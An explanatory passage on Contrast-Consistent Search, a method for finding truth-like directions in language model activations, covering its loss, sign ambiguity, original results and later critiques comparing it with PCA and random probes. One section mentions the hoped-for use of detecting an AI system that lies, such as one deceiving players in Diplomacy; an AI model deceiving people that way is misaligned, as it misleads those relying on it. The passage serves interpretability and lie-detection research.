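With this version, constant guesses of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good, and the loss for the cat example falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

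### What the confidence loss does in practice

Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence loss to keep the probe from answering 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested whether the loss has any other effect. They identified two ways a linear probe without a bias term can give 0.5 for every training example. Its weights can all be zero, or they can point in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Such directions exist whenever there are fewer training activations than coordinates, which is common.

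Schouten and Bloem blocked both routes and trained probes on the consistency loss alone, using activations from Llama-2-7b. If the confidence loss had no other function, these probes should have worked about as well as CCS. On five datasets where CCS averaged between 87% and 100%, they averaged between 58% and 74%. Probes trained on the confidence loss alone did much better, at 81% to 100%. (They couldn't call every text false, because without a bias term the scores on normalized training activations always average zero.)

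According to Schouten and Bloem, a probe can easily be consistent along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. All its probabilities are then close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 whatever the texts mean. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, where it is less likely to be consistent by accident. But this also favours any feature with a large effect on the activations, even if it is unrelated to truth.

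### From two probabilities to an answer

After training, p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They needn't agree exactly, so CCS averages them:

probability of "Yes" = ½ [p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

In the cat example, this is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, and CCS answers "Yes" because 0.85 is above 0.5.

The average is above 0.5 exactly when p(x+) is larger than p(x−). Since the sigmoid always increases, this happens exactly when

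w·(x+ − x−) > 0

The bias b affects training but cancels out of the final answer, which depends only on the direction w and the difference between the two normalized activations.

A probe can give the right answer without being consistent, so high accuracy doesn't show that it has the logical structure that motivated the method. Suppose a probe assigned a probability of 0.95 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.90 to "Are cats mammals? No". Both probabilities would be high even though the texts contradict each other, but the probe's answer would still be "Yes", with a probability of 0.525. A result of 0.85 also doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right, and Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities among the improvements still to be made.

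### Which group is the true one?

The loss is zero in both of the last two rows of the loss table. A probe can therefore reach zero loss by giving every true text a probability of 1 and every false text 0, or by doing the reverse. CCS can sort the texts into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. This is called the sign ambiguity because multiplying w and b by −1 swaps the groups.

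(For imperfect probes, the original loss does change a little when the groups are swapped. The cat example becomes 0.1 and 0.8, with a loss of 0.02 instead of 0.05. But that comes from the bias towards low probabilities and doesn't help to identify the true group.)

Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each set of test answers both ways and reporting the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels, but only to choose between two options. It also means that no probe can score below 50%, and one that gets three quarters of the questions wrong counts as 75% accurate. The effect is small for pure guessing, since independent coin flips on 400 test questions would average about 52%. But an untrained probe's answers aren't independent coin flips, so 52% isn't a safe baseline for it.

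*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still used the same scoring rule when it compared CCS with a newer method. It also reported CCS's accuracy at the best-performing layer, and choosing that layer also requires labels.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues also describe how to identify the true group without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" in group A and "Paris is in Japan" in group B. If the groups are true and false statements, exactly one of these statements is true. The combined statement "Paris is in France and Paris is in Japan" must therefore be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. Joining the statements with "or" instead gives a statement that must be true.

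They suggest this could work in principle, provided the model can handle "and". The probe also has to work on compound sentences, which may look quite different from its training data. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used this idea to make CCS fully unsupervised.

Even if the trick works perfectly, it only determines which label each group gets, not whether the probe separated the statements by truth. If the probe had separated statements that most people believe from statements that most people reject, the test would give the same result, because most people would also reject the claim that Paris is in both France and Japan.

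A few labeled examples can also resolve the sign ambiguity. EleutherAI, whose researchers worked on a successor to CCS in 2023, picked whichever sign did better on labeled examples. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for these methods, instead uses Platt scaling, which adds a learnable scale and offset to the probe's scores, so that a negative scale swaps the groups.

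### Training the probe

Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset, or 500 when no more were available, and used 60% of them for training. Each run started with random weights of total length 1 and adjusted them to reduce the loss using AdamW, a standard optimizer, for 1,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01. Training is quick because the probe has only one weight per coordinate plus a bias.

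The result can depend on the random starting point, so "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" runs the procedure ten times and keeps the probe with the lowest loss. Selecting by loss avoids the labels needed to measure accuracy, but it assumes that probes with lower loss tend to be more accurate.

The effect of the starting point depends on the data. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starts on each dataset. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99% in nearly every run. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 runs of each experiment to show this spread.

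*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), however, used labels to select probes. It ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of held-out factual questions correctly. This is reasonable for studying how a working probe behaves later in a conversation. But anyone using CCS to answer questions that nobody can check would have to assume that probes accurate on checkable questions are also accurate on these.

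CCS works only if the model's activations already contain a direction that separates true statements from false ones, so that a labeled probe would succeed on them. Burns and colleagues note that this requires the model to be able to evaluate whether a statement is true and to actually do so as it processes the text. They don't know exactly when these conditions hold.

### Two simpler ways to find a direction

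Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that use the same contrast pairs and normalization but drop the CCS loss. Both begin by subtracting one activation from the other in each pair:

c = x+ − x−

Anything that affects both halves equally cancels out. That should remove most of the topic's effect, which can mislead ordinary PCA, and leave mainly the difference between a true text and a false one.

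The simpler of the two methods runs PCA on these differences and takes the direction along which they vary most. It labels a question "Yes" if the projection of c onto this direction is on one side of zero and "No" if it is on the other. In the normalized table above, c is (2, 0) for the cat question and (−2, 0) for the Paris question, so PCA picks the first coordinate and separates the two questions correctly. PCA has no random starts to choose between, but it has the same sign ambiguity as CCS.

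Burns and colleagues objected on theoretical grounds to relying on variance. Someone could make a network's activations ten times larger in one direction and adjust the later layers to compensate. The network would behave the same, but PCA might pick a different direction.

Their other method, bimodal salience search, avoids this by looking for a direction along which the differences form two tight, well-separated clusters. Writing s = w·c for the score of each pair, it minimizes

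[variance of the negative scores + variance of the other scores] / variance of all scores

For example, the scores −3, −1, 1 and 3 give a ratio of (1 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. The scores −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 are spread almost as widely but form much tighter clusters, so their ratio is about 0.005. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes neither ratio. The search runs from 20 random starts and keeps the direction with the lowest ratio.

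Both methods answer according to the sign of w·c, and CCS's averaging reduces to the same rule. On the same pairs, the three methods therefore differ only in how they choose w. In the original experiments, the two simpler methods were almost as accurate as CCS.

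## What the original experiments on six models found

Across five language models, CCS answered 71.2% of test questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that a model's knowledge can be recovered from its activations without labels. But most of the average gain of four points comes from one model, and two simpler methods achieved much of it.

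### Six models and ten datasets

The six models have three different designs. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are trained to fill in blanks, and they process text but don't generate it. GPT-J generates text from left to right, as ChatGPT does. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder and a decoder.

Burns and colleagues tested the six models on ten existing datasets. Two are about whether a review is positive (IMDB and Amazon), two about the topic of a text (AG News and DBpedia), two about what can be concluded or answered from a passage (RTE and QNLI), and two about the most likely cause, effect or ending of a story (COPA and Story Cloze). The other two are BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, and PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks. They balanced each dataset so that the two possible answers were equally common, worded each task in about nine ways, and averaged the results.

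Most of these tasks are about a given text, so "true" often means that "positive" is the right word for a film review. People can easily agree on the answers, so, as with labelled probes, high accuracy can't distinguish what the model represents as true from what a person would say.

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the models' zero-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly without being shown examples. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer questions like these, so the researchers first fine-tuned both on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They used the fine-tuned models' answers for this comparison and ran CCS on the same models. As a ceiling, they trained logistic regression on the correct labels, using the activations of both halves of each contrast pair.

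| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe | CCS minus calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% | +5.7 |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | +1.7 |
| Average of these five | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% | +4.0 |
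| T0 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% | −12.9 |

The averages leave out T0 because its training covered nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, which inflates its zero-shot accuracy. Its results are still informative about CCS. The labelled probe scored 90.5% on T0's activations, so they contained a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The direction CCS found scored 77.6%. Training a single CCS probe on all ten datasets raised this to 84.8%, but barely changed the average for the other models.

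### Where the four points come from

T5 accounts for more than half of CCS's total gain over calibrated zero-shot. Without T5, the average gain would have been just under 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than calibrated zero-shot.

Burns and colleagues describe the 4-point difference as highly statistically significant. The ten test sets contain 3,800 examples in total, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.8 points. The difference is around five standard errors, which rules out a lucky choice of questions. The choice of models could still have been lucky. The five gains range from −2.2 to +12.7 points and their average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so another five models could easily have shown no average gain.

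The GPT-J result is the most relevant to today's chatbots, which also generate text from left to right. CCS was clearly more accurate than GPT-J's own answers, but its accuracy of 61.7% was still poor compared with about 50% for guessing and 78.1% for a probe trained on labels. Bashkansky and colleagues later investigated why CCS does badly on left-to-right models and improved its accuracy.

CCS was also less sensitive to wording than calibrated zero-shot. When Burns and colleagues varied the prompt for a task, the standard deviation of accuracy was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. This may be partly because they trained each CCS probe on all the wordings together. The labelled probe's accuracy varied even less, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which suggests that activations in general depend less on wording than outputs do.

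### Why calibration matters

Language models often favor one answer regardless of the question. Suppose a model scores "positive" above "negative" by 3, 2.5, 1 and 0.5 for four film reviews, and only the first two reviews are positive. The model answers "positive" every time and gets half of them right, even though its margins are larger for both positive reviews than for either negative one.

Calibration fixes this by moving the cut-off. Instead of answering "positive" whenever the score for "positive" is higher, the calibrated version requires

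score for "positive" > score for "negative" + γ

and chooses γ so that half of all the answers are "positive". In the example, a γ of 1.75 gets all four reviews right. This doesn't require a label for any particular review, but it does rely on knowing that half of them are positive, which is true here because Burns and colleagues balanced the datasets.

Calibration raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS beat the uncalibrated answers by 8.4 points, more than twice its advantage over the calibrated answers that Burns and colleagues used as their baseline.

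The calibrated comparison is fairer because normalization gives CCS a similar correction. Normalization subtracts a separate mean from each half of the contrast pairs, so the average of w·(x+ − x−) is zero for any w. A CCS probe therefore can't assign the same answer to every normalized example, which is what the uncalibrated model did with the film reviews.

### Seven absurd answers

A probe for latent knowledge would be most useful when a model's output is wrong but its activations contain the right answer. To create such a case, Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers before each test question. According to these answers, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and the square root of a banana is 42. Because language models imitate the text they are given, Burns and colleagues hoped the models would answer the test question wrongly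 even if their activations contained the right answer.

On UnifiedQA, this seemed to work. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The prefix had little effect on the other models. Across all five, average zero-shot accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 65.4%, and GPT-J's rose by 3.2 points. On DeBERTa, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy by 3.1 points but zero-shot accuracy by only 0.8. The claim that CCS is robust to misleading prompts therefore depends on one model, because the prompts didn't mislead the others much.

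Even on UnifiedQA, robustness depended on where the activations came from. The main results for this model use the encoder, which had the lower CCS loss. When Burns and colleagues used the decoder instead, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. They conclude that earlier parts of the network are less closely tied to the output and that CCS can exploit this. That seems right, but anyone applying CCS to a model that gives false answers would have to know which part of the network to take activations from.

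A bigger problem with the interpretation is that a prefix with correct answers affected the models in much the same way, as Burns and colleagues note in a footnote. The false answers may therefore not be what lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. A string of unrelated questions before a film review is a strange input, and models often do worse on strange inputs.

Burns and colleagues looked for evidence of imitation in the words to which UnifiedQA assigned the highest probability after IMDB reviews. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With it, many of the top words were irrelevant to sentiment, and a lot of them were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. They regard this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text. But answering a question about a film review with a number suggests that the model was confused, not that it represented the review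 as positive and output "negative" anyway. The experiment shows that encoder activations can stay informative when outputs get worse, but not that CCS can recover a correct answer that a model represents internally while it outputs a different one.

### Answers that aren't in the output

A model about to output "positive" must encode that answer in its last layer, so a probe that only matched the model's output wouldn't be very surprising. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for cases where CCS was clearly more accurate than the output. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS was more accurate on activations from the middle of the network than on those from the end, which would be odd if it were only detecting the answer the model was about to give.

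Burns and colleagues also ran a more direct test on DeBERTa without the MNLI fine-tuning. During pretraining, DeBERTa mostly learns to guess hidden words. When no word is hidden, its most likely output at each position is the word already there, which reveals very little. They gave it Amazon reviews with no hidden words and put the proposed answer ("positive" or "negative") before the review, so that the last token was part of the review, not the answer.

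CCS still got 93.7% right, about the same as with the fine-tuned model and the usual prompts. A calibrated comparison of the model's output scores for "positive" and "negative" at the last token got 71.6% right. This is good evidence that CCS can find information that the output barely contains, but it comes from one model and one easy dataset, and the output was uninformative because it was read at the last token, not because the model was answering falsely.

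### Transfer and very small training sets

A CCS probe trained on one dataset might have learned something specific to it, such as which of two labels is more often correct. Burns and colleagues checked this by training on each dataset and testing on all the others, including tasks with different answer words. For most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the test task itself. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 points better than probes trained on each task separately. They speculate that this is because right and wrong answers differ more sharply in the activations when the task is easy.

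Burns et al. conclude that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task. Two details of their method weaken this evidence. First, they normalized the activations separately for each dataset, so applying a probe to a new task requires a batch of unlabelled pairs from that task. Second, their scoring rule picks the better of the two possible signs for each test set. A probe could therefore get full credit on both film reviews and news topics even if it put correct answers on opposite sides for the two tasks. Marks and Tegmark saw this kind of reversal between "larger than" and "smaller than" in LLaMA-2-13B.

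CCS also needed surprisingly little data. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 or more pairs, drawing 32 random samples of each size, and tested it on every wording of the task. More pairs helped, but CCS sometimes did well with only one, though this varied a lot between datasets. (They trained on the wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and finding that wording takes labels.)

When CCS is trained on a single contrast pair, almost any direction along which the two activations differ can bring the loss close to zero, given large enough weights and a suitable bias. The loss therefore does very little to distinguish truth from other differences between the activations. When a probe trained this way works, the likely explanation is that the two activations differ mainly in a way related to truth, and a method could exploit that without the CCS loss.

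### The two simpler methods

Two simpler methods came close to CCS's 71.2% average. PCA on pair differences averaged 70.1%, and bimodal salience search, which looks for two tight clusters, averaged 70.2%. In the first version of the paper, from December 2022, Burns and colleagues reported 69.2% and 69.8% for these methods and the same 71.2% for CCS, so the revision roughly halved CCS's lead over PCA.

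| Model | CCS | PCA on pair differences | Bimodal salience search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| T5 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| Average | 71.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% |

CCS outperforms calibrated zero-shot by four points, and PCA achieves nearly three points of that gain even though it does not require a probe's probabilities to be consistent. On RoBERTa, PCA outperforms both CCS and the model's own answers.

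Burns and colleagues present this as good news, since it means truth is a prominent enough feature in models for even crude methods to find. But the result fits poorly with their explanation of CCS. They motivated the method by arguing that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, yet searching for that structure added only about one point of accuracy. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalization, which all three methods use.

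### What Burns and colleagues didn't test

The paper suggests that a method like CCS could detect when a model lies. If an AI system learned to deceive other players in the board game Diplomacy, for example, its activations might still represent the truth. Burns and colleagues did not test this because they knew of no setup for evaluating a lying model. They say that CCS might need changes to recover the truth of a text instead of what the model says. They also wanted to extend the method beyond yes-no questions, handle questions without clear-cut answers, and close the 12.5-point gap between CCS and the labelled probe.

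In a separate account for alignment researchers, Burns wrote more frankly that the paper didn't show that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, in either current or future models. He guessed that the models of the time represented only something like the human answer. He also said the results didn't show that these models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS could recover knowledge that people lack. He considered CCS a prototype that still occasionally scored no better than chance. He hoped that further consistency checks would eventually isolate a model's own view, because he thought a model should contain only a few features that behave like truth.

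He claimed that unlabelled activations are enough to sort right answers from wrong ones with fairly high accuracy. He hadn't been sure beforehand that this was possible, and several other researchers said it surprised them too.

### Reception

The paper came out a year after the report on eliciting latent knowledge, when many alignment researchers were trying to make progress on that problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, called the paper "Very Dignified Work!" Burns and colleagues presented it as a poster at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2023.

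Skeptics soon pointed out that a method that is wrong 29% of the time can't establish whether an AI system is safe, and that the prefix had misled only one model. Some researchers came to think their colleagues had overrated the experiments but were right to value the idea of searching without labels. By December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues were arguing that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it relates to knowledge.

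## Reruns and comparisons with simpler methods

Most critics of CCS in 2023 reproduced its reported accuracy but cast doubt on the explanation for it. In the blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger got high accuracy from CCS, then showed that many other probes also scored well, including some untrained ones. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) averaged 71.1% with CCS on a different mix of models and datasets, almost the same as the original 71.2%. PCA on pair differences averaged 73.1%.

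Two other studies got poor accuracy, but only after changing the data. Levinstein and Herrmann used a new model and new statements. Angsten and Hays, in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, made one answer much more common than the other. Both studies show conditions under which CCS stops working, without showing that the original figures were wrong. Bashkansky and colleagues looked for the causes of the low accuracy on GPT-J, which Burns and colleagues had reported themselves.

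### Roger's rerun

Roger used UnifiedQA, the model on which CCS had done best, and GPT-J, the one closest to today's chatbots. He kept only the datasets on which a probe trained on labels scored at least 90%, so the activations certainly contained the information CCS was meant to find. He ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

He warned that the code released with the paper contained major bugs, and used a modified version. CCS still reached 92% on UnifiedQA in one of his experiments, so the bugs can't explain why the method appeared to work. He also confirmed the paper's claim that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each. This would be unlikely if CCS were picking up an unrelated quirk of each dataset.

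### Probes that nobody trained

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the models' own answers and with labelled probes, but not with untrained probes. Roger tested the random weights from which CCS starts, without training them, and they averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets.

Picking the better sign explains only a little of this. For 400 independent coin flips, the number of correct answers averages 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. Its average distance from 200 is about 8, so picking the better sign raises the average score for guessing to about 208 out of 400, or 52%. The other 23 points must come mostly from how the activations cluster.

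A probe answers according to the sign of w·c, where c is the difference between the two activations in a pair. Suppose the differences for questions whose answer is "Yes" scatter around a point d, and those for "No" questions scatter around −d. Almost any direction w then puts the two centres on opposite sides of zero. A random probe will tend to get most of the questions right or most of them wrong, and the scoring rule turns the second outcome into the first. If the scatter is bell-shaped and extends in many directions, the average accuracy of random probes is roughly

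½ + arctan(r)/π

where r is the length of d divided by the typical distance of a point from its own centre. With no separation, r is 0 and the average is 50%. When r is 1, the average is exactly 75%, and individual probes land anywhere between 50% and 100%. A random-probe score of 75% therefore suggests that the difference between "Yes" and "No" questions is about as large as all the other variation put together.

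Burns made a similar point in his reply to Roger. He took the result as a little more evidence that accurate directions are prominent in the activations. But he doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA had been trained to answer questions and film reviews are easy. He also objected to Roger's description of CCS as not better than random "by a huge margin", since raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the error rate by a factor of five.

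Fry and colleagues included random probes in their comparison, which tests both of these replies. On IMDB film reviews, random probes averaged 79% with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder and 81% with DeBERTa's. On GPT-Neo, which generates text from left to right, they averaged only 56% over five datasets, much as Burns expected. However, DeBERTa's random probes also got 71% on BoolQ, which isn't an easy dataset. Averaged over all models and datasets, random probes scored 63.9% and CCS 71.1%, so CCS made a fifth fewer errors, a smaller margin than in Burns's example.

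Burns agreed that future work should use random probes as a baseline. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used CCS to separate harmful statements from safe ones in 16 models, and counted an accuracy of 75% or more as strong separation. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how random probes score on the same statements, though they might well score lower than on film reviews.

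### Twenty probes or one?

If untrained probes do this well, there could be many good directions, and CCS might be finding only one of them. Roger tested this with a procedure suggested by Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and it declined only slightly over all 20.

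Roger replied to Burns that at least 20 truth-like features were candidates for the model's own view, and that combinations of them were often good candidates as well. Just choosing which of the 20 to include allows about a million combinations. This cast doubt on Burns's hope that there would be only a few candidates and that a little extra information would be enough to choose between them.

Burns answered that the 20 probes might all express the same function. When two groups of points are far apart in a space with many dimensions, many flat boundaries separate them. Suppose, in two dimensions, that every true text has the activation (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). The probe (1, 0) classifies them perfectly. If we erase the first coordinate, the activations become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the probe (0, 1) classifies them perfectly too. The two probes are at right angles but classify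 every text the same way. With 20 coordinates there would be 20 such probes, and any combination of them with positive weights would also produce the same classifications.

Roger's next experiment is consistent with this explanation. He instead erased a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, and the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. In the example, this direction is (1, 1), and erasing it moves every point to (0, 0). A commenter reproduced the pattern with invented points, and Roger agreed that it wasn't specific to neural networks, though he knew of datasets that behave differently.

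Burns thought this result suggested that there was only one truth-like feature, and that CCS found a direction good enough for reading it but not the right one for erasing it. As a simple improvement, he proposed using CCS to sort the texts into two groups and then taking the difference between the groups' averages as the direction, which would need no labels.

Whether the 20 probes are one function or several depends on how often they disagree, which can't be determined from their accuracies alone. Two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time could agree on anywhere from 83% to 99% of questions, depending on how many mistakes they share. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 84%. Roger's experiment shows that the direction CCS returns isn't unique. Burns readily accepted this and said he had never claimed it was unique. The experiment doesn't show that the model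 has 20 different notions of truth, but it is a good reason not to treat a CCS direction as the place where a model stores truth, especially in experiments that erase or change activations.

### Accurate but inconsistent

The original paper illustrates CCS with a chart in which nearly all the probe's answers are confidently "Yes" or confidently "No". Roger learned from Burns that the chart showed the training questions. When he redrew it for test questions, there was an extra peak around 0.5. The probe often gave both halves of a pair a high probability, or both a low one, so the average of the two conflicting estimates was near 0.5. On some datasets the average test loss was above 0.2, the lowest loss possible when every input gets the same probability.

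Accuracy stayed high because these inconsistent probes still usually scored the right answer higher. Roger concluded that CCS works well because it finds a region of the activations that carries relevant information, not because of how well the probe satisfies the logic of truth. He recommended more training data or stronger limits on the weights.

Burns conceded the point about the chart and corrected the paper. He thought the loss on new questions mattered much less, because CCS doesn't use labels, so anyone with a batch of hard questions can include them in the training data. He saw CCS as a way of sorting examples into two groups, to be judged by accuracy. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a tool, but it does less to support the original explanation of why CCS works, because a probe that is consistent only on the pairs used to fit it hasn't found a feature with the logical structure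 of truth.

Fry and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy on BoolQ. With activations from the encoder of a smaller version of UnifiedQA, the CCS probe gave very confident outputs but got only 52% of the questions right. With activations from the decoder, most of its outputs were close to 0.5, yet it got 98% right. They suggest that researchers stop treating the outputs as probabilities.

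### Left-to-right models

In the original experiments on GPT-J, the text always ended with the proposed answer. Roger tried adding text after it. A full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer. The same additions had no effect on UnifiedQA.

He tentatively suggests that the last layer of a left-to-right model mainly contains information used to predict the next token. Right after an answer, this may include whether the answer was correct, but after "Mark for this question:", other information matters more. Consistent with this, CCS handled the extra words better when he used activations from eight layers earlier in the 28-layer model.

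The explanation is incomplete, because labelled probes still did well on the last layer with the extra words in place, which Roger couldn't account for. Their success shows that a weighted sum could still extract the information, so the failure was in CCS's search for it. One would expect this if CCS depends on the right answer being among the most prominent differences between the two halves of a pair.

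Bashkansky and colleagues also studied GPT-J, and replicated an earlier improvement to CCS by Belrose and Alex Mallen. They examined the effect of putting several answered questions before the test question. They also added a baseline called early exit, which passes an activation from a middle layer directly to the model's output stage to get the answer the model would have given at that point. This is a more demanding comparison for CCS than the final output. Burns and colleagues had argued that CCS finds information the output lacks, partly because it did well in the middle of the network. If an early exit from the same layer is just as accurate, the advantage comes from stopping early rather than from CCS.

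### Why PCA does nearly as well

Soon after the paper came out, some alignment researchers pointed out how close its two simpler methods came to CCS. In the first version, PCA on pair differences achieved 97% of CCS's average accuracy, and bimodal salience search 98%. With the figures in Burns and colleagues' revised table, both come to between 98% and 99%:

70.1 / 71.2 = 0.985 and 70.2 / 71.2 = 0.986

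These ratios slightly overstate how close both methods come to CCS, because guessing already gets half the questions right. If we count only the accuracy above 50%, both methods achieve about 95% of what CCS does. Farquhar and colleagues later found that CCS did no better than PCA in their experiments.

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had already used PCA on pair differences in 2016. They subtracted the vectors for ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and applied PCA to the differences to find a direction for gender. Burns and colleagues added a way to make such pairs for truth without knowing which half is true.

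It seems odd at first that PCA should do so well, since it contains no rule about probabilities adding up to 1. But it turns out to favour something similar. Take a direction w, and call the scores of the two halves of a pair X = w·x+ and Y = w·x−. PCA looks for the w of length 1 that makes the variance of X − Y as large as possible. By the definition of variance,

Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] − (E[X − Y])²

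where E stands for the average over all pairs. Normalization has already made the averages of X and Y zero, so the last term vanishes. Expanding the square gives

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term, including its minus sign, is large when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The table shows the result for three invented directions, each with two pairs.

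| Scores (X, Y) of the two pairs | E[X²] + E[Y²] | −2E[XY] | Var(X − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

PCA picks the first direction, on which the scores are both confident and opposite. CCS would prefer it too.

PCA uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair, so a pair with scores 3 and 1 contributes as much to the variance as a pair with scores 1 and −1. CCS penalizes the first pair because its scores mark both statements as true. PCA also doesn't limit how much one pair can contribute, so a pair with a very large difference can count for more than many ordinary ones. The sigmoid in CCS limits this effect because it flattens out at large scores.

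### Turning CCS into PCA

Fry and colleagues built a loss that covers the range between the two. In the same notation, it is

λ·E[(X + Y)²] − (1 − λ)·E[(X − Y)²]

X + Y is zero when the two scores are exactly opposite, so the first term penalizes inconsistency. The second term favours a large gap between the scores. λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the balance between the two terms. When λ is 0, only the gap counts, and the method becomes PCA on pair differences.

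They first chose λ to make the resulting direction as similar as possible to the one CCS finds. The best values were all 0.9 or higher, which puts most of the weight on consistency. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The direction from the new loss had a similarity of 0.63 to the CCS direction. This is fairly close, since separate runs of CCS averaged only 0.78 with each other. The similarity between the PCA and CCS directions was 0.17.

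They then chose the λ that gave the highest accuracy on the training questions. This uses labels, so the results in the "Best λ" column of the table below aren't label-free. Every figure is an average over IMDB, Amazon, BoolQ, RTE and AG News.

| Activations from | Random probes | CCS | PCA | Best λ | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 63.6% | 68.6% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 88.4% |
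| UnifiedQA decoder | 62.9% | 83.1% | 75.3% | 81.8% | 91.4% |
| DeBERTa | 72.9% | 77.4% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0% | 55.1% | 57.4% | 59.0% | 75.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 71.1% | 73.1% | 75.6% | 86.7% |

PCA's lead over CCS in average accuracy isn't reliable. CCS was more accurate in 11 of the 20 combinations of dataset and activations, and most of the gap comes from AG News on DeBERTa, where PCA got 82.5% and CCS 50%. CCS was clearly better than PCA on UnifiedQA's decoder, but slightly worse than random probes on GPT-Neo.

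PCA and CCS get very similar accuracy even though they find very different directions. Fry and colleagues conclude that the exact loss isn't essential and that the contrast pairs are responsible for most of the success. But the pairs aren't always enough. On AG News, labelled probes scored between 94% and 96% on all four sets of activations, while CCS never got above 60%. The activations separated right answers from wrong ones, but some other difference between the pairs was apparently easier for CCS to find. In late 2025, Schouten and Bloem still described the CCS loss as only partly understood.

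### Plain statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30b using short statements and their negations, like "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", the kind of example used to explain the method. Most of the original contrast pairs were long prompts, such as a film review followed by "positive" or "negative". Levinstein and Herrmann drew their statements from the scientific facts and companies datasets that they had used for labelled probes.

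Across various settings, the probes usually reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50%, the lowest possible score, and 57%. The table gives the results for a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output for plain statements | Average output for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 57% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
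| 52 | 0.013 | 50% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

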